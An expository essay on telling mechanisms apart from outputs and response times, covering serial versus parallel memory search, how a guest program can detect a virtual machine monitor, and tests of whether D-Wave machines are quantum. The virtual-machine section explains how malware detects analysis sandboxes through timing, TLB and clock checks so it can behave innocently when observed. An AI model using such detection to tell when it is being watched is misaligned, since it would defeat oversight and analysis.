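The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* calls this *relative complexity evidence*. Problems that are harder for people should also be harder for a good model. By this standard, a program that takes as long to search a list of one digit as a list of six is a poor model of Sternberg's students, even if it never gives a wrong answer.

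A program could also fake the pattern by storing a "yes" or "no" for every list and test digit, along with a delay taken from Sternberg's line, much as McDermott's conversation table stores its delays. Pylyshyn would not accept this as a model of memory. In his view, response time indicates how much processing a person does, and a model should reproduce it by doing a corresponding amount of processing, not by calculating a time and reporting it. This is a reasonable demand of an explanation, but it doesn't help someone who can only measure response times tell whether a delay was stored or came from processing.

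People can produce misleading delays too. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn discusses an experiment by Stephen Kosslyn in which people memorised a map, imagined looking at one place on it, and pressed a button when they could "see" another. They took longer when the places were further apart, and many researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in some kind of space. When Pylyshyn and his colleagues instead asked people to imagine a light going out at one place and coming on at another, the time no longer depended on the distance. He suspects that people in the original experiment took longer because they knew that looking across a longer distance takes longer. If so, the delays reflected what people knew about the world rather than how their minds store images.

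### A parallel search with the same response times

Sternberg's limit on parallel searches assumed that each comparison runs as fast in a long list as in a short one. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, recounts how several researchers, including himself, realised around 1970 that a parallel search could produce a straight line if it had a limited *capacity*, the amount of work it can do in a given time. When more comparisons share the same capacity, each one runs more slowly.

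Two items are enough to show the problem. Suppose a serial search takes an exponentially distributed time, with a mean of 40 milliseconds, to compare each item. An exponential distribution means that a comparison still running has the same chance of finishing in the next millisecond, about 1 in 40, however long it has already taken. The search takes 40 milliseconds on average for the first item and another 40 for the second, for a mean total of 80.

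Now suppose that a parallel search has the same total capacity and divides it equally between the two items:

1. Each item gets half the capacity, so its chance of finishing is 1 in 80 per millisecond.
2. The chance that one or the other finishes is 1/80 + 1/80 = 1/40 per millisecond. The wait until one of them finishes is therefore exponential with a mean of 40 milliseconds.
3. The remaining item then gets all the capacity, and its chance of finishing rises to 1 in 40 per millisecond. The time it has already spent makes no difference, because exponential durations have no memory. Its remaining time is also exponential with a mean of 40 milliseconds.

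In both searches, the total time is the sum of two independent exponential times, each with a mean of 40 milliseconds. The probability that the search is still running after t milliseconds is (1 + t/40)e^(−t/40), which is about 0.29 at 100 milliseconds. The two searches therefore have the same full distribution of completion times as well as the same average, so timing more trials of this kind would never distinguish them. This is exact *mimicry*, in which one mechanism reproduces all the observable data of another.

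By the same reasoning, a capacity-sharing search of a longer list of n items takes 40n milliseconds on average, so the average time rises in a straight line with nearly the slope Sternberg found. The table compares this search with the kind of parallel search he ruled out, in which each comparison has its own capacity and takes 40 milliseconds on average, however many others are running.

| Items on the list | Serial search, mean ms | Parallel, shared capacity, mean ms | Parallel, separate capacity, mean ms |
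|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 83 |
| 6 | 240 | 240 | 98 |

The mimicry doesn't depend on exponential times, though they make the arithmetic easier. If the items need a fixed amount of work in total, and the search uses its full capacity until every item is finished, the time to finish is the total work divided by the capacity, whether the search works on the items one at a time or all at once.

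Townsend and Dirk Vorberg proved in the 1970s that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent in this way. Townsend stresses that the equivalence is between mathematical descriptions and does not make a parallel machine run like a serial one. An interrupted parallel search may leave several comparisons partly done, while an interrupted serial search leaves at most one. So the two can differ in their intermediate work even when they take the same time.

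Townsend concluded that a flat line, with response times staying the same as the list grows, is fairly good evidence for a parallel search, since a serial search could produce one only by speeding up each comparison in proportion to the length of the list. A rising straight line shows mainly that capacity is limited. He complained that many researchers in 1990 still treated it as proof of a serial search, more than twenty years after others had pointed out the problem.

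### Slowing one item at a time

Townsend describes several experiments that could better distinguish serial from parallel search. In one design, every item on display is a target, and people respond as soon as they find one. A serial search takes just as long with two targets as with one, because it needs only one comparison in either case. A parallel search with separate capacity is faster with two targets, because the first comparison to finish is enough. With the exponential times used above, the average would fall from 40 milliseconds to 20.

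But a capacity-sharing search would still take 40 milliseconds on average to find one of two targets, the same as the serial search. Townsend says many other limited-capacity parallel searches do speed up, so the test can detect some of them. The test also depends on people stopping at the first match, which Sternberg's students did not seem to do.

Another design measures accuracy. An experimenter might show five items together for 200 milliseconds, then show them again one by one for 200 milliseconds each. If people search serially, they have only about 40 milliseconds for each item when the items appear together, so they should be less accurate than when the items appear one by one. Two early experiments that used this design with visual displays supported parallel processing.

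Researchers later applied a *factorial* design to Sternberg's own task. This design keeps the number of items fixed and makes each item easy or hard to compare, in every combination. Sternberg had introduced an earlier version in 1969, whose data could support only a serial arrangement of separate stages. Townsend and others worked out what parallel processes would do in the same experiment.

Suppose an easy item takes 40 milliseconds to compare, a hard one takes 80, and the search has to finish both. In a serial search, the comparison times add up. In a parallel search with separate capacity for each item, the slower item sets the total time, so if one item is already hard, making the other hard too adds no time. Researchers measure this with an *interaction contrast*, which is the time with both items hard, minus the two times with only one hard, plus the time with both easy.

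| | Serial | Parallel, separate capacity | Parallel, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy | 80 ms | 40 ms | 80 ms |
| One easy, one hard | 120 ms | 80 ms | 120 ms |
| Both hard | 160 ms | 80 ms | 160 ms |
| Interaction contrast | 0 ms | −40 ms | 0 ms |

The test distinguishes the serial search from the parallel search with separate capacity. It keeps the list the same length, because changing the length caused the trouble in Sternberg's experiment. However, the last column shows that a parallel search can still mimic a serial one if it passes spare capacity from one item to another.

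Researchers can learn more from the same data by using the whole distribution of response times. For each combination of easy and hard items, they find the probability that a person has not yet responded at time t, and calculate the contrast from these probabilities. Suppose that by time t an easy comparison has finished with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.5. If the two comparisons run in parallel and independently, the probability that at least one is unfinished is 0.36 for two easy items, 0.60 for one of each and 0.75 for two hard ones. The contrast is 0.75 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.36 = −0.09. This is minus the product of the two differences between easy and hard, −(0.3 × 0.3), so it can never be positive.

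A serial search gives a curve that starts negative, because very early responses come mostly from trials with two easy items, and then turns positive, because very late responses come mostly from trials with two hard items. The area under the curve equals the contrast of the average times, which is zero for a serial search, so the negative and positive parts have equal area. These shapes don't depend on a particular probability distribution, such as the exponential.

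### Five people, two kinds of search

Five people in Belgrade did a version of Sternberg's task designed for this method. On each trial they memorised two short nonsense words, such as MAL and NAM, and then said whether a third word was one of them. To make a comparison hard, the experimenters used words that sounded alike. For example, NAL is hard to tell from both MAL and NAM, but easy to tell from VAS and FAV. The test word came either 700 or 2,000 milliseconds after the list. The analysis used only trials on which the right answer was "no", because people can be sure of a "no" only after checking both words.

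Each person completed about 5,000 trials, compared with 144 test trials for each student in Sternberg's first experiment. This many trials made it possible to analyse each person separately. Errors were below 1% overall. The table shows which kind of search each person's times matched and gives the interaction contrast where it was statistically significant.

| Participant | 700 ms delay | 2,000 ms delay |
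|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serial | Serial |
| 2 | Serial | Parallel (−21 ms) |
| 3 | Parallel (−37 ms) | Parallel (−43 ms) |
| 4 | Serial | Parallel (−27 ms) |
| 5 | Serial | Parallel (−36 ms) |

If the researchers had averaged the five people's times, they would have found no interaction and concluded that everyone searched serially. An average can therefore hide a mixture of serial and parallel searches. Sternberg's straight line is an average over eight people, and his delay was two seconds. At that delay, four of the five people in Belgrade seemed to search in parallel. The experiments used different materials and list lengths, so this doesn't show that Sternberg's students did the same.

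The results for a parallel search are more convincing than those for a serial one. A contrast near zero might mean that the search was serial, or that the data were too noisy to reveal an interaction. In the five cases classed as serial, the estimated power of the test was between 0.09 and 0.35. Such estimates are always low when a result is not significant, so they add little beyond a reminder that an interaction is easy to miss. Most of the curves had the expected serial shape, which supports the classification, though participant 4's curve at the short delay fitted poorly.

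All these conclusions depend on *selective influence*, the assumption that making one item harder slows only the comparison with that item. Capacity sharing violates this assumption because a harder item takes capacity from the other. The "serial" results could therefore also come from a parallel search that shares capacity in this way. The tests also depend on the assumptions that people check both items before saying "no" and that similar-sounding words do not make them switch to another kind of search.

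According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that a serial, exhaustive search is still the best explanation.

### From milliseconds to steps

Buller raises a more general objection by asking what evidence could distinguish between computational models that all give exactly the same answers as a person. Errors can't do this, because a model that matches all of a person's outputs also matches their mistakes. People's accounts of their own thinking are often unreliable, and nobody notices its smallest steps. He concludes that response time is the only kind of behavioural evidence that might distinguish the models.

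Comparing a model with response times, though, requires knowing how long each step takes. Suppose a model uses 10 steps for problem P and 20 for problem Q, but people take longer to solve P. A defender of the model can explain the mismatch by saying that the brain carries out the steps for Q faster. Buller notes that neurons take between 0.2 and 0.5 milliseconds to fire, depending on their type. If each step is one firing, 10 steps at 0.5 milliseconds take 5 milliseconds and 20 steps at 0.2 milliseconds take 4, so the model can still fit the result.

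Buller connects this to a dispute about how mental states relate to brain states. According to *token physicalism*, every computational state is some brain state, but the same computational state might be a different kind of brain state each time. According to *type physicalism*, each kind of computational state always corresponds to the same kind of brain state. Buller argues that if only token physicalism is true, there is no reason to expect a step to take the same time on different occasions, so response times cannot favour one model over another.

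An obvious reply is that P takes longer than Q every time, for everyone, and that the brain is unlikely to use slow steps for P every time by coincidence. Buller agrees, but he thinks we can call this coincidence improbable only because we already assume that the brain carries out the same step in the same way, which is what type physicalism says.

Even type physicalism is enough only if the longer procedure contains every step of the shorter one plus others, because it must then take longer, whichever kinds of brain state carry out the steps. If the two procedures use different steps, each model must also specify which kind of brain state carries out each step, so that researchers can work out how long it should take. Buller concludes that psychologists cannot confirm computational models without also studying the brain.

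I think Buller is right that response times need some assumption connecting steps to time, but he asks for more than the argument requires. A step only has to take a stable amount of time, and it can do so even if its physical form changes. A computer may store the same number in a different memory cell on each run and still read it equally fast. Buller could reply that the cells are all of one kind, but then "the same kind of brain state" may mean little more than "a state that takes the same time", which we can test without looking inside the brain.

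Pylyshyn offers a broader reply to people who doubt that behaviour can decide between models. Every science has only a finite set of observations, and countless theories fit them. With enough changes to the laws of physics, one could maintain that the Earth is flat. Scientists reject such theories because they need a new adjustment for each new observation, and a model of memory that assigned new speeds to its steps after every experiment should be rejected for the same reason. Myra Smith, a psychologist in Buller's audience, also pointed out that real competing models never make exactly the same predictions about behaviour. Buller accepted this, but said he was concerned with the logic of choosing between models that do make the same predictions.

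Factorial experiments avoid part of Buller's problem because they don't require converting steps into milliseconds. Researchers need to know that a hard item slows its own comparison without affecting the other, but they don't need to know how long either should take. Knowledge of the brain could still help, for instance by showing whether two comparisons share a limited capacity, which the response times in these experiments don't show.

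Buller also considers the possibility that computational states correspond to different kinds of brain state in different people. Response times could then test a model of one person's memory but not a model of human memory in general. The Belgrade experiment suggests a similar limit for a simpler reason. People who did the same task with almost no errors did not all seem to search in the same way.

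## A program running on a virtual machine

A *virtual machine* is a copy of a computer made in software, with its own processor, memory and devices. The software that creates it is called a *virtual machine monitor*, or hypervisor, and whatever runs inside is called the guest. Cloud companies use monitors to rent one physical computer to many customers at once, and security companies use them to run suspicious programs safely.

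In this case the observer is a program trying to tell whether it is running on a real machine or a virtual one. A virtual machine often means that an analyst is watching, so some malware authors write programs that behave innocently on one. A guest that could read only the results of its own instructions would be an output-only observer of its platform, but most guests can also read a clock. Lecture notes from MIT's *Virtual Machines* (2011) describe the usual goal as making it impossible for a guest to tell the two kinds of machine apart, which is more than the standard definition of a virtual machine requires.

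### What a monitor has to reproduce

Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg published the definition in 1974. They require three things of a monitor:

- *Equivalence*: a program behaves as it would on the real machine, except for differences caused by timing or by the resources available.
- *Efficiency*: the processor runs all harmless instructions directly, without the monitor stepping in.
- *Resource control*: a program cannot change how much memory or other resources it has without going through the monitor.

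The timing exception exists because the monitor sometimes must run many instructions in place of one, and because other virtual machines may be using the same hardware. A program that relies on an operation taking a fixed time could therefore give a different result. The resource exception exists because the monitor itself takes up memory, so a program that asks for all of the real machine's memory would get it on the real machine but not under the monitor. Popek and Goldberg suggest thinking of the virtual machine as a copy of a slightly smaller real one.

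Dropping the efficiency requirement would have avoided some of these differences, but then an interpreter that executed every instruction in software would count as a monitor. Such an interpreter may use hundreds of real instructions for each guest instruction, according to *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization* (Adams and Agesen, 2006).

Popek and Goldberg also compare the two machines when a program halts, not after a given number of instructions. Their definition therefore covers what a program computes but doesn't specify how much work the platform does to compute it.

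### Trap and emulate

The computers of the time had two modes. In supervisor mode, which the operating system used, every instruction was available. In user mode, some instructions caused a *trap*, in which the processor stopped the program, saved its state and jumped to a fixed routine. A monitor can keep control of the machine by running the whole guest, including its operating system, in user mode. Whenever an instruction traps, the monitor works out what the instruction would have done on the real machine and updates the virtual machine to match.

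This works only if every troublesome instruction traps. Popek and Goldberg call an instruction *privileged* if it traps in user mode but not in supervisor mode. They call it *sensitive* if it can change the mode or the program's memory allocation, or if its effect depends on the mode or the program's location in real memory. They proved that a monitor can be built for a conventional computer of that generation if all its sensitive instructions are privileged.

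The proof uses a function f that matches each state of the real machine with a state of the virtual one. If the monitor occupies the first k memory locations, for example, f moves the contents of location i on the real machine to location i + k. The proof has to show that running a program on the real machine and then applying f gives the same state as applying f first and then running the program under the monitor.

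1. An instruction that is not sensitive has the same effect in both places, because its effect doesn't depend on the mode or on the program's position in memory.
2. A sensitive instruction traps, and the monitor has a routine that reproduces its effect.
3. If each instruction preserves the match, so does any finite sequence of them.

Step 2 assumes that the monitor can have a suitable routine for every instruction. Popek and Goldberg guarantee this with a lookup table that lists the resulting state for every possible starting state. The table could be extremely large, like Block's conversation table, and they regard it as a last resort that no real computer needs.

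The x86 processors in most personal computers did not meet the theorem's condition. Adams and Agesen give the example of popf, an instruction that sets several processor flags, including one that controls whether devices can interrupt the current program. In user mode, popf does not change that flag and does not trap, so if a guest operating system tried to switch interrupts off, the monitor could not record the change.

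VMware worked around this by translating the guest operating system's code into safe code as it ran. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. Intel and AMD later added a *guest mode* to their processors, which made trap-and-emulate possible on x86.

### What happens to one instruction

Suppose a guest program reads a number from a device through an input port. With guest mode, the read goes as follows:

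1. The processor reaches the read instruction and leaves guest mode, an event called an *exit*. It saves the guest's registers, loads the monitor's and records the reason for the exit.
2. The monitor finds out which port the guest tried to read and consults its software model of the device.
3. The monitor puts the number that the device would have returned into the guest's saved register, and moves the guest's saved position past the read instruction.
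4. The processor reloads the guest's registers and returns to guest mode. The guest continues with the number it asked for.

If the device model is accurate, the guest receives the same number as on real hardware, but producing it takes more work. Tosatti (2010), an engineer at Red Hat, timed a similar operation, a write to a port, on a 2.6 GHz processor. The monitor had control after 400 cycles (ticks of the processor's clock), finished running its exit handler after 800, and finished looking for the right device model after 1,800. Restoring the rest of the host computer's state brought the total to 3,800.

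An exit to the monitor also disturbs the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. One of them, the *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB), stores recent translations from a program's memory addresses to physical ones. The monitor's code and data also need TLB entries, which can displace the guest's. The guest's first few memory accesses after the exit may then be slower.

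Adams and Agesen measured several operations on a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 under a software monitor that translates code and a hardware-assisted monitor that uses guest mode.

| Operation | Real machine, cycles | Software monitor, cycles | Hardware-assisted monitor, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a port | 3,209 | about 210 | 15,826 |
| Handling a page fault | 1,093 | 3,927 | 11,242 |
| Calling a subroutine and returning | 11 | 51 | 11 |

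An unusually fast operation can reveal that a program is running on a virtual machine. The port read is about five times slower than normal under the hardware-assisted monitor but fifteen times faster under the software one, because reading a value from a model of the chip in memory is quicker than waiting for the real chip.

Exits have become faster. *Software Techniques for Avoiding Hardware Virtualization Exits* (Agesen, Mattson and colleagues, 2012) reports that the hardware's part of an exit and return took 3,963 cycles on a 2005 processor and 784 on a 2011 one. But virtual machines on current AMD processors still run in the same loop of exit, handling and return, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026).

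### Compatible but not transparent

In 2007 some security researchers hoped to build virtual machine monitors that no guest could detect, and others feared that attackers would install one underneath a victim's operating system. Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, who included developers of commercial monitors, argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that a transparent monitor was infeasible. A monitor is *compatible* if ordinary software runs correctly on it, and *transparent* if even a determined program cannot distinguish it from real hardware. In their view, both groups mistakenly assumed that since monitors had become compatible and fast, making them transparent would take only a little more work.

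They sort the differences into three kinds. *Logical* differences are in what the machine appears to be or how its instructions behave. VMware's monitor always presented the same old Intel chipset, so a virtual machine might appear to have two AMD processors and 8 GB of memory on an Intel motherboard from the 1990s. No physical computer could have this combination, but operating systems run on it without trouble, so the developers had little reason to change it. They could fix any one such difference, but modern devices are complicated, new ones keep appearing, and each newly emulated device brings bugs that might also reveal the monitor.

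*Resource* differences arise because the monitor shares the processor, memory and caches with its guests. The researchers wrote a program that estimates the size of the TLB twice, the second time while repeatedly causing exits. Under a monitor the second estimate is smaller, because the monitor's entries take up part of the TLB. The monitor could hide this by simulating the TLB in software for every memory access, but that would make the guest extremely slow.

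*Timing* differences include how long operations take, how much those times vary and how the times of different operations compare. Reading a device register might take 100 cycles on real hardware but a single cycle on a virtual machine that has the value in its cache. Accessing memory that the monitor protects can cause a hidden page fault, which changes the access time by as much as a factor of 1,000.

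The guest can compare operations with each other, so neither faster hardware nor a uniformly slow clock would remove these differences. In Adams and Agesen's figures, slowing the clock to about a fifth of its speed would make the hardware-assisted port read look normal, but the page fault would still seem to take twice as long as it should, and the subroutine call would seem to take about 2 cycles instead of 11.

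The monitor would have to correct every operation separately, which at the extreme means simulating the whole computer cycle by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues put the slowdown at about 10 times for emulators that reproduce only the logical behaviour of hardware, and about 25,000 times for one that also reproduces its timing, so that simulating one second of the guest's time takes almost seven hours.

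Virtual machine monitors are fast because their developers optimise for what guests usually do. A guest that does something unusual can make a monitor slow down sharply, so this optimisation also makes the monitor easier to detect.

### Clocks the monitor does not control

Changing a guest's clock is fairly easy. Gupta, Yocum and colleagues (2006), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, slowed the clock to test software on networks faster than any they could buy. Their modified monitor can let ten real seconds pass while the guest's clock advances by one second. Data arriving at 1 gigabit per second in real time then arrives at 10 gigabits per second by the guest's clock.

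The same effect is a problem for a monitor that needs to stay hidden, because slowing the guest's clock does not slow the clocks on other computers. On Adams and Agesen's computer, a million port reads take 0.84 seconds without a monitor and 4.2 seconds under the hardware-assisted monitor. The monitor can set the guest's clock to show that only 0.84 seconds have passed. But if the guest sends one message to another computer before the reads and another after, that computer will receive them more than four seconds apart and can report the gap.

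Garfinkel and colleagues point out that almost any communication can serve as a clock, including small variations in when data packets arrive, so the monitor cannot realistically falsify them all. Careful simulation makes the problem worse because the time the monitor spends getting local details right puts the guest's clock further behind the outside world. A guest with several processors can also make its own clock by running a counter on one processor while another does something that involves the monitor.

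If the guest has no outside source of time, a cycle-accurate simulator could return the right value for every instruction, including those that read the clock. The guest's record would then match one from a real machine, however long each simulated second took, so the guest could not detect the simulation.

Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, built a monitor that hides nearly all information about real time from its guest. They wanted to stop one cloud customer from using timing to steal another's secrets, not to hide the monitor. The guest's clock shows only how many instructions the guest has executed. The guest has a single virtual processor, because a second one could act as a clock by counting. The monitor holds messages until the end of a fixed interval, and each interval can leak at most one bit of information about real time, so the limit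 is 1,000 bits a second with 1-millisecond intervals and 10 bits a second with 100-millisecond intervals.

Some computing tasks lose less than 10% of their speed, but tasks that wait for the network or a disk slow down more, because each exchange takes two or three extra intervals. The monitor is still not transparent, because its clock counts one cycle per instruction, unlike a real processor's. A guest could therefore detect that the platform is unusual, but not how long anything really takes.

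### How far the argument reaches

Garfinkel and colleagues call transparency "fundamentally infeasible", but most of their evidence concerns the resources it would take. They show that each way of hiding a monitor takes a lot of resources or exposes the monitor elsewhere, and they admit that their list of detection methods is incomplete. This is a good reason to expect that nobody will build a fast, hidden monitor for a networked computer, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

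*On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (Guri, 2025) gives a proof that no hypervisor can reproduce a machine's behaviour exactly and add no delay. No guest could detect such a "perfect" hypervisor, for the reason given above about matching records. But a guest could install a copy of the hypervisor inside itself, then another inside that. If each copy needs at least μ units of memory, k copies need at least kμ, which eventually exceeds what the machine has. The hypervisor is then not perfect, because either the next copy fails to start or the hypervisor does extra work to hide the shortage.

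The real machine would also run out of memory, but one layer later. Guri's result is thus a strict version of the resource exception that Popek and Goldberg had allowed. It also compares a virtual machine with the computer that hosts it, so the theorem does not rule out that a monitor on a large, fast computer could imitate a small, slow one and have resources to spare. Garfinkel and colleagues answer that, in practice, attackers could avoid any machine that performs like a desktop from 10 or 20 years earlier.

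Brengel, Backes and Rossow (2016), in *Detecting Hardware-Assisted Virtualization*, tested whether programs without special privileges could use timing and cache effects to detect Intel's guest mode, in which virtual machines run. Their three methods had an average power of 99.4%. By combining several checks, they also flagged all 31 malware-analysis systems they tested, although they had inferred from the processor models that these systems were virtual.

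One of their trials directly tested the argument about falsified clocks. A company let them test an analysis system that it sold as resistant to detection, and they detected its monitor. The company then changed the monitor to subtract its own running time from the guest's clock. After this change, direct timing gave results like those from a real machine, but the TLB test still detected the monitor, because correcting the clock does not restore the TLB entries that the monitor pushed out.

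In a trial on a research network, the cache test missed three of the six virtual machines because they used larger memory pages than the test was designed for. On one real machine, it was right only 73.1% of the time, perhaps because other programs were disturbing the cache. The researchers also note that AMD's hardware lets a monitor turn off the exit their methods rely on, though a monitor that watches its guest closely would still need other exits.

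Hiding a virtual machine from malware is less useful if the malware's targets also run virtual machines. Garfinkel and colleagues expected virtual machines to become so common that malware that avoided them would miss too many targets. Nine years later, Brengel and colleagues replied that most home computers still weren't virtual machines, so criminals who attacked the general public lost little by avoiding them.

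Cloud customers can use timing to find out how much of the processor their virtual machine is getting. *Platform-Agnostic Steal-Time Measurement in a Guest Operating System* (2018) describes a method in which the guest runs a small task and compares the time it takes with the time it should take on an undisturbed processor. A much longer time suggests that the monitor is giving processor time to other machines, and the customer can then move elsewhere.

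This comparison needs a clock that the monitor has not altered. According to *TriHaRd* (2025), recent Intel and AMD processors can provide one for virtual machines that use their protected modes. If the monitor shifts the guest's clock during an exit, Intel's version detects the change and raises an error when the guest tries to resume.

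## Testing whether a D-Wave machine is quantum

In the early 2010s, the Canadian company D-Wave was selling machines that it described as quantum computers. Outside researchers wanted to know whether quantum effects helped to produce the answers or whether the machines worked like a noisy ordinary computer. They had less evidence to work with than malware checking for a virtual machine, which can often detect one by timing its own instructions.

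A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a *superposition*, a combination of both that becomes 0 or 1 when measured. Qubits can also be *entangled*, which means that describing each one separately doesn't fully describe the group. Laptop transistors also depend on quantum mechanics, so *How “Quantum” is the D-Wave Machine?* (Shin, Smith and colleagues, 2014) sets a stricter standard for quantum computers. It argues that even one built for a single purpose should show large-scale quantum behaviour, which in practice means large-scale entanglement.

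### The problem the machine accepts

The D-Wave One accepts only one kind of problem. It has a set of *spins*, variables that are each +1 or −1. The user chooses a coupling J for each connected pair of spins and a local field h for each spin, and the machine looks for the arrangement with the lowest energy:

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σ hᵢsᵢ

A coupling of +1 lowers the energy when two spins match, and a coupling of −1 lowers it when they differ. Sometimes no arrangement of spins satisfies every coupling. For example, if four spins form a ring with three couplings of +1 and one of −1, at least one coupling is always unsatisfied, so the lowest energy is −2 instead of −4. With 108 spins there are about 3 × 10³² possible arrangements.

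Ordinary computers often tackle such problems with *simulated annealing*, which imitates the slow cooling of a metal. The program flips spins at random. It keeps every flip that lowers the energy and some that raise it, so it can escape a poor arrangement that no single flip improves. As the simulated temperature falls, it accepts fewer flips that raise the energy.

*Quantum annealing* uses physical qubits. A strong magnetic field, the transverse field, first puts every qubit in an equal superposition of +1 and −1. The machine then weakens this field while strengthening the couplings, and finally reads the spins. The hope is that the qubits can tunnel through energy barriers that simulated annealing has to climb over. But a run on the D-Wave One took 5 microseconds, much longer than a single qubit could keep its quantum state undisturbed, so it was reasonable to suspect that heat alone produced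 the results.

Albash, Vinci and colleagues (2014), in *Consistency Tests of Classical and Quantum Models for a Quantum Annealer*, describe D-Wave's machines as commercial computers that users can access only through an input-output interface. But one team got access to the inside of a later model, the D-Wave Two, and found entangled states of eight qubits during annealing. Albash and colleagues point out that entanglement could occur during a run without affecting the final answer, so finding it doesn't settle whether the machine uses it to compute.

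### Random problems on 108 qubits

Boixo, Rønnow and colleagues (2013), in *Quantum annealing with more than one hundred qubits*, tested a D-Wave One at the University of Southern California, on which 108 of the 128 qubits worked. They generated 1,000 problems of that size by setting each coupling at random to +1 or −1, and ran each problem 1,000 times. A problem's success probability is the share of runs that reached the lowest energy. They then gave the same problems to three computer models:

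- simulated annealing
- *classical spin dynamics*, which treats each qubit as a small magnet that turns smoothly under the influence of its neighbours
- *simulated quantum annealing*, which uses random sampling to imitate a quantum annealer

The machine solved some problems on almost every run and others on almost none, with few in between. Simulated quantum annealing produced the same two groups. Simulated annealing produced one broad group in the middle. Spin dynamics also produced two groups, but different problems were in its low-success group.

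No model could be expected to match the machine perfectly, because calibration errors in the chip made its success probability differ between equally hard forms of the same problem. Boixo and colleagues could produce these forms by swapping the meanings of +1 and −1 for some spins and changing the signs of the couplings accordingly. A later version of their paper, part of which Shin and colleagues reproduce, scores each comparison so that 1 means a mismatch no larger than this variation.

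| Compared with the D-Wave One | Groups of problems | Mismatch score |
|---|---|---|
| The same machine, problems disguised | Two | About 1 |
| Simulated quantum annealing | Two | About 1.2 |
| Simulated annealing | One | Over 2.24 |
| Classical spin dynamics | Two | About 9.5 |

Boixo and colleagues also attributed the difficulty of the hard problems to small energy gaps. In quantum annealing, the system can end up in a wrong state when the gap between the lowest energy state and the next one becomes very small. They estimated the gaps for five easy and five hard problems, and the hard ones typically had additional small gaps partway through the run. They concluded that the machine performs quantum annealing.

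However, simulated quantum annealing is a program for an ordinary computer. A PC running it would have matched the D-Wave One's success probabilities almost as well as a second D-Wave One would have.

Timing did not rule out an ordinary computer either. Excluding the time to program the chip and read the result, the machine needed three runs, or 15 microseconds, to solve a typical problem with 99% probability. (If each run succeeds 80% of the time, all three fail only 0.8% of the time.) Simulated quantum annealing was much slower, but well-optimised simulated annealing took about 4 microseconds on an eight-core processor and 0.8 on a graphics chip.

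### A classical model that fits as well

The physicists John Smolin and Graeme Smith soon pointed out that a classical model of rotating magnets could also divide the problems into easy and hard. Several members of Boixo's team replied that the model's success probabilities on individual problems correlated poorly with the machine's. Such problem-by-problem comparisons then became the main evidence that the machine was quantum.

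Smolin and Smith joined Seung Woo Shin and Umesh Vazirani to look for a classical model that matched the correlations too. In their model, each qubit is a magnet pointing at some angle θ, and the energy at time t is

H(t) = −A(t) Σ sin θᵢ − B(t) Σ Jᵢⱼ cos θᵢ cos θⱼ

where A is the strength of the transverse field and B the strength of the couplings, both taken from D-Wave's own schedule. At each step the program picks a random new angle for each magnet and accepts or rejects it by the rule that simulated annealing uses for flips. At the end, a magnet counts as +1 or −1 according to the sign of cos θ. Every magnet has a definite angle at every moment, so the model contains no entanglement.

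On Boixo and colleagues' random problems, the model's success probabilities had a correlation of about 0.91 with the machine's. Those of simulated quantum annealing had a slightly lower correlation with the machine's, and a correlation of about 0.99 with the model's. When two models are this similar, any machine that has a correlation of 0.91 with one must have a correlation between 0.84 and 0.96 with the other. The random problems therefore had little power to distinguish between the two models, regardless of how the machine worked.

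Shin and colleagues suggest a reason. The chip's qubits come in 16 clusters of up to eight, with many couplings inside each cluster and fewer between clusters. In the model, each cluster settles early and then behaves like a single large spin, so a 108-spin problem effectively becomes a 16-spin problem.

Boixo and colleagues had shown that their quantum model fitted better than two classical models. This was evidence against those two, but not against a third that nobody had yet tried. Similarly, in the dispute over serial and parallel memory search, the straight line ruled out only the parallel searches that psychologists had considered.

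### Inputs chosen to separate the models

The next step was to find problems on which the models disagree. Albash and colleagues ran one such problem, with eight spins, on a D-Wave Two. Four core spins form a ring, and each has one outer spin attached. All the couplings are +1, the core spins have local fields of +1, and the outer spins have local fields of −1.

This problem has 17 best arrangements, all with energy −8. If the core spins are all +1, each outer spin's field pulls it towards −1 as hard as its coupling pulls it towards +1, so it can point either way. That gives 2⁴ = 16 *clustered* arrangements. The remaining, *isolated* arrangement has all eight spins at −1. All 17 are correct answers, but the models predict different frequencies for them.

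Simulated annealing reaches the isolated arrangement at least as often as the average clustered one. Quantum annealing almost never reaches it, because a weak transverse field lowers the energy of arrangements with spins that can flip freely, and the isolated arrangement has no such spins. An earlier experiment on a D-Wave One had agreed with the quantum prediction, but it could not rule out Shin and colleagues' magnets, which also almost never reach the isolated arrangement.

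Albash and colleagues therefore multiplied all the couplings and fields by a factor α between 0 and 1. Reducing α makes heat more important relative to the couplings and fields. In an early version of their paper, both the machine and a quantum model favoured the isolated arrangement when α was small. The magnets favoured the clustered arrangements at every α, so the researchers rejected the magnet model.

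Shin and colleagues replied within weeks in *Comment on “Distinguishing Classical and Quantum Models for the D-Wave Device”* (2014). They argued that small α is an odd place to look for quantum behaviour, because heat dominates there. Small errors in the machine's settings also matter most at small α, and their model had assumed perfect settings. When they added a small random error to each local field, the model's magnets also came to favour the isolated arrangement at small α. They did not try to match the exact figures, because they knew too little about the inside of the machine.

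Albash and colleagues accept this point in their revised paper and compare the models on other features of the same outputs, such as how often each of the 16 clustered arrangements appears. The quantum model produces all 16 equally often, but the magnet model most often produces the one in which every outer spin is −1. This is because heat tilts the core magnets slightly away from +1, say to 0.9. An outer spin's coupling then pulls it towards +1 with strength 0.9, while its field pulls it towards −1 with strength 1, so it leans towards −1. Random errors in the fields do not remove this preference.

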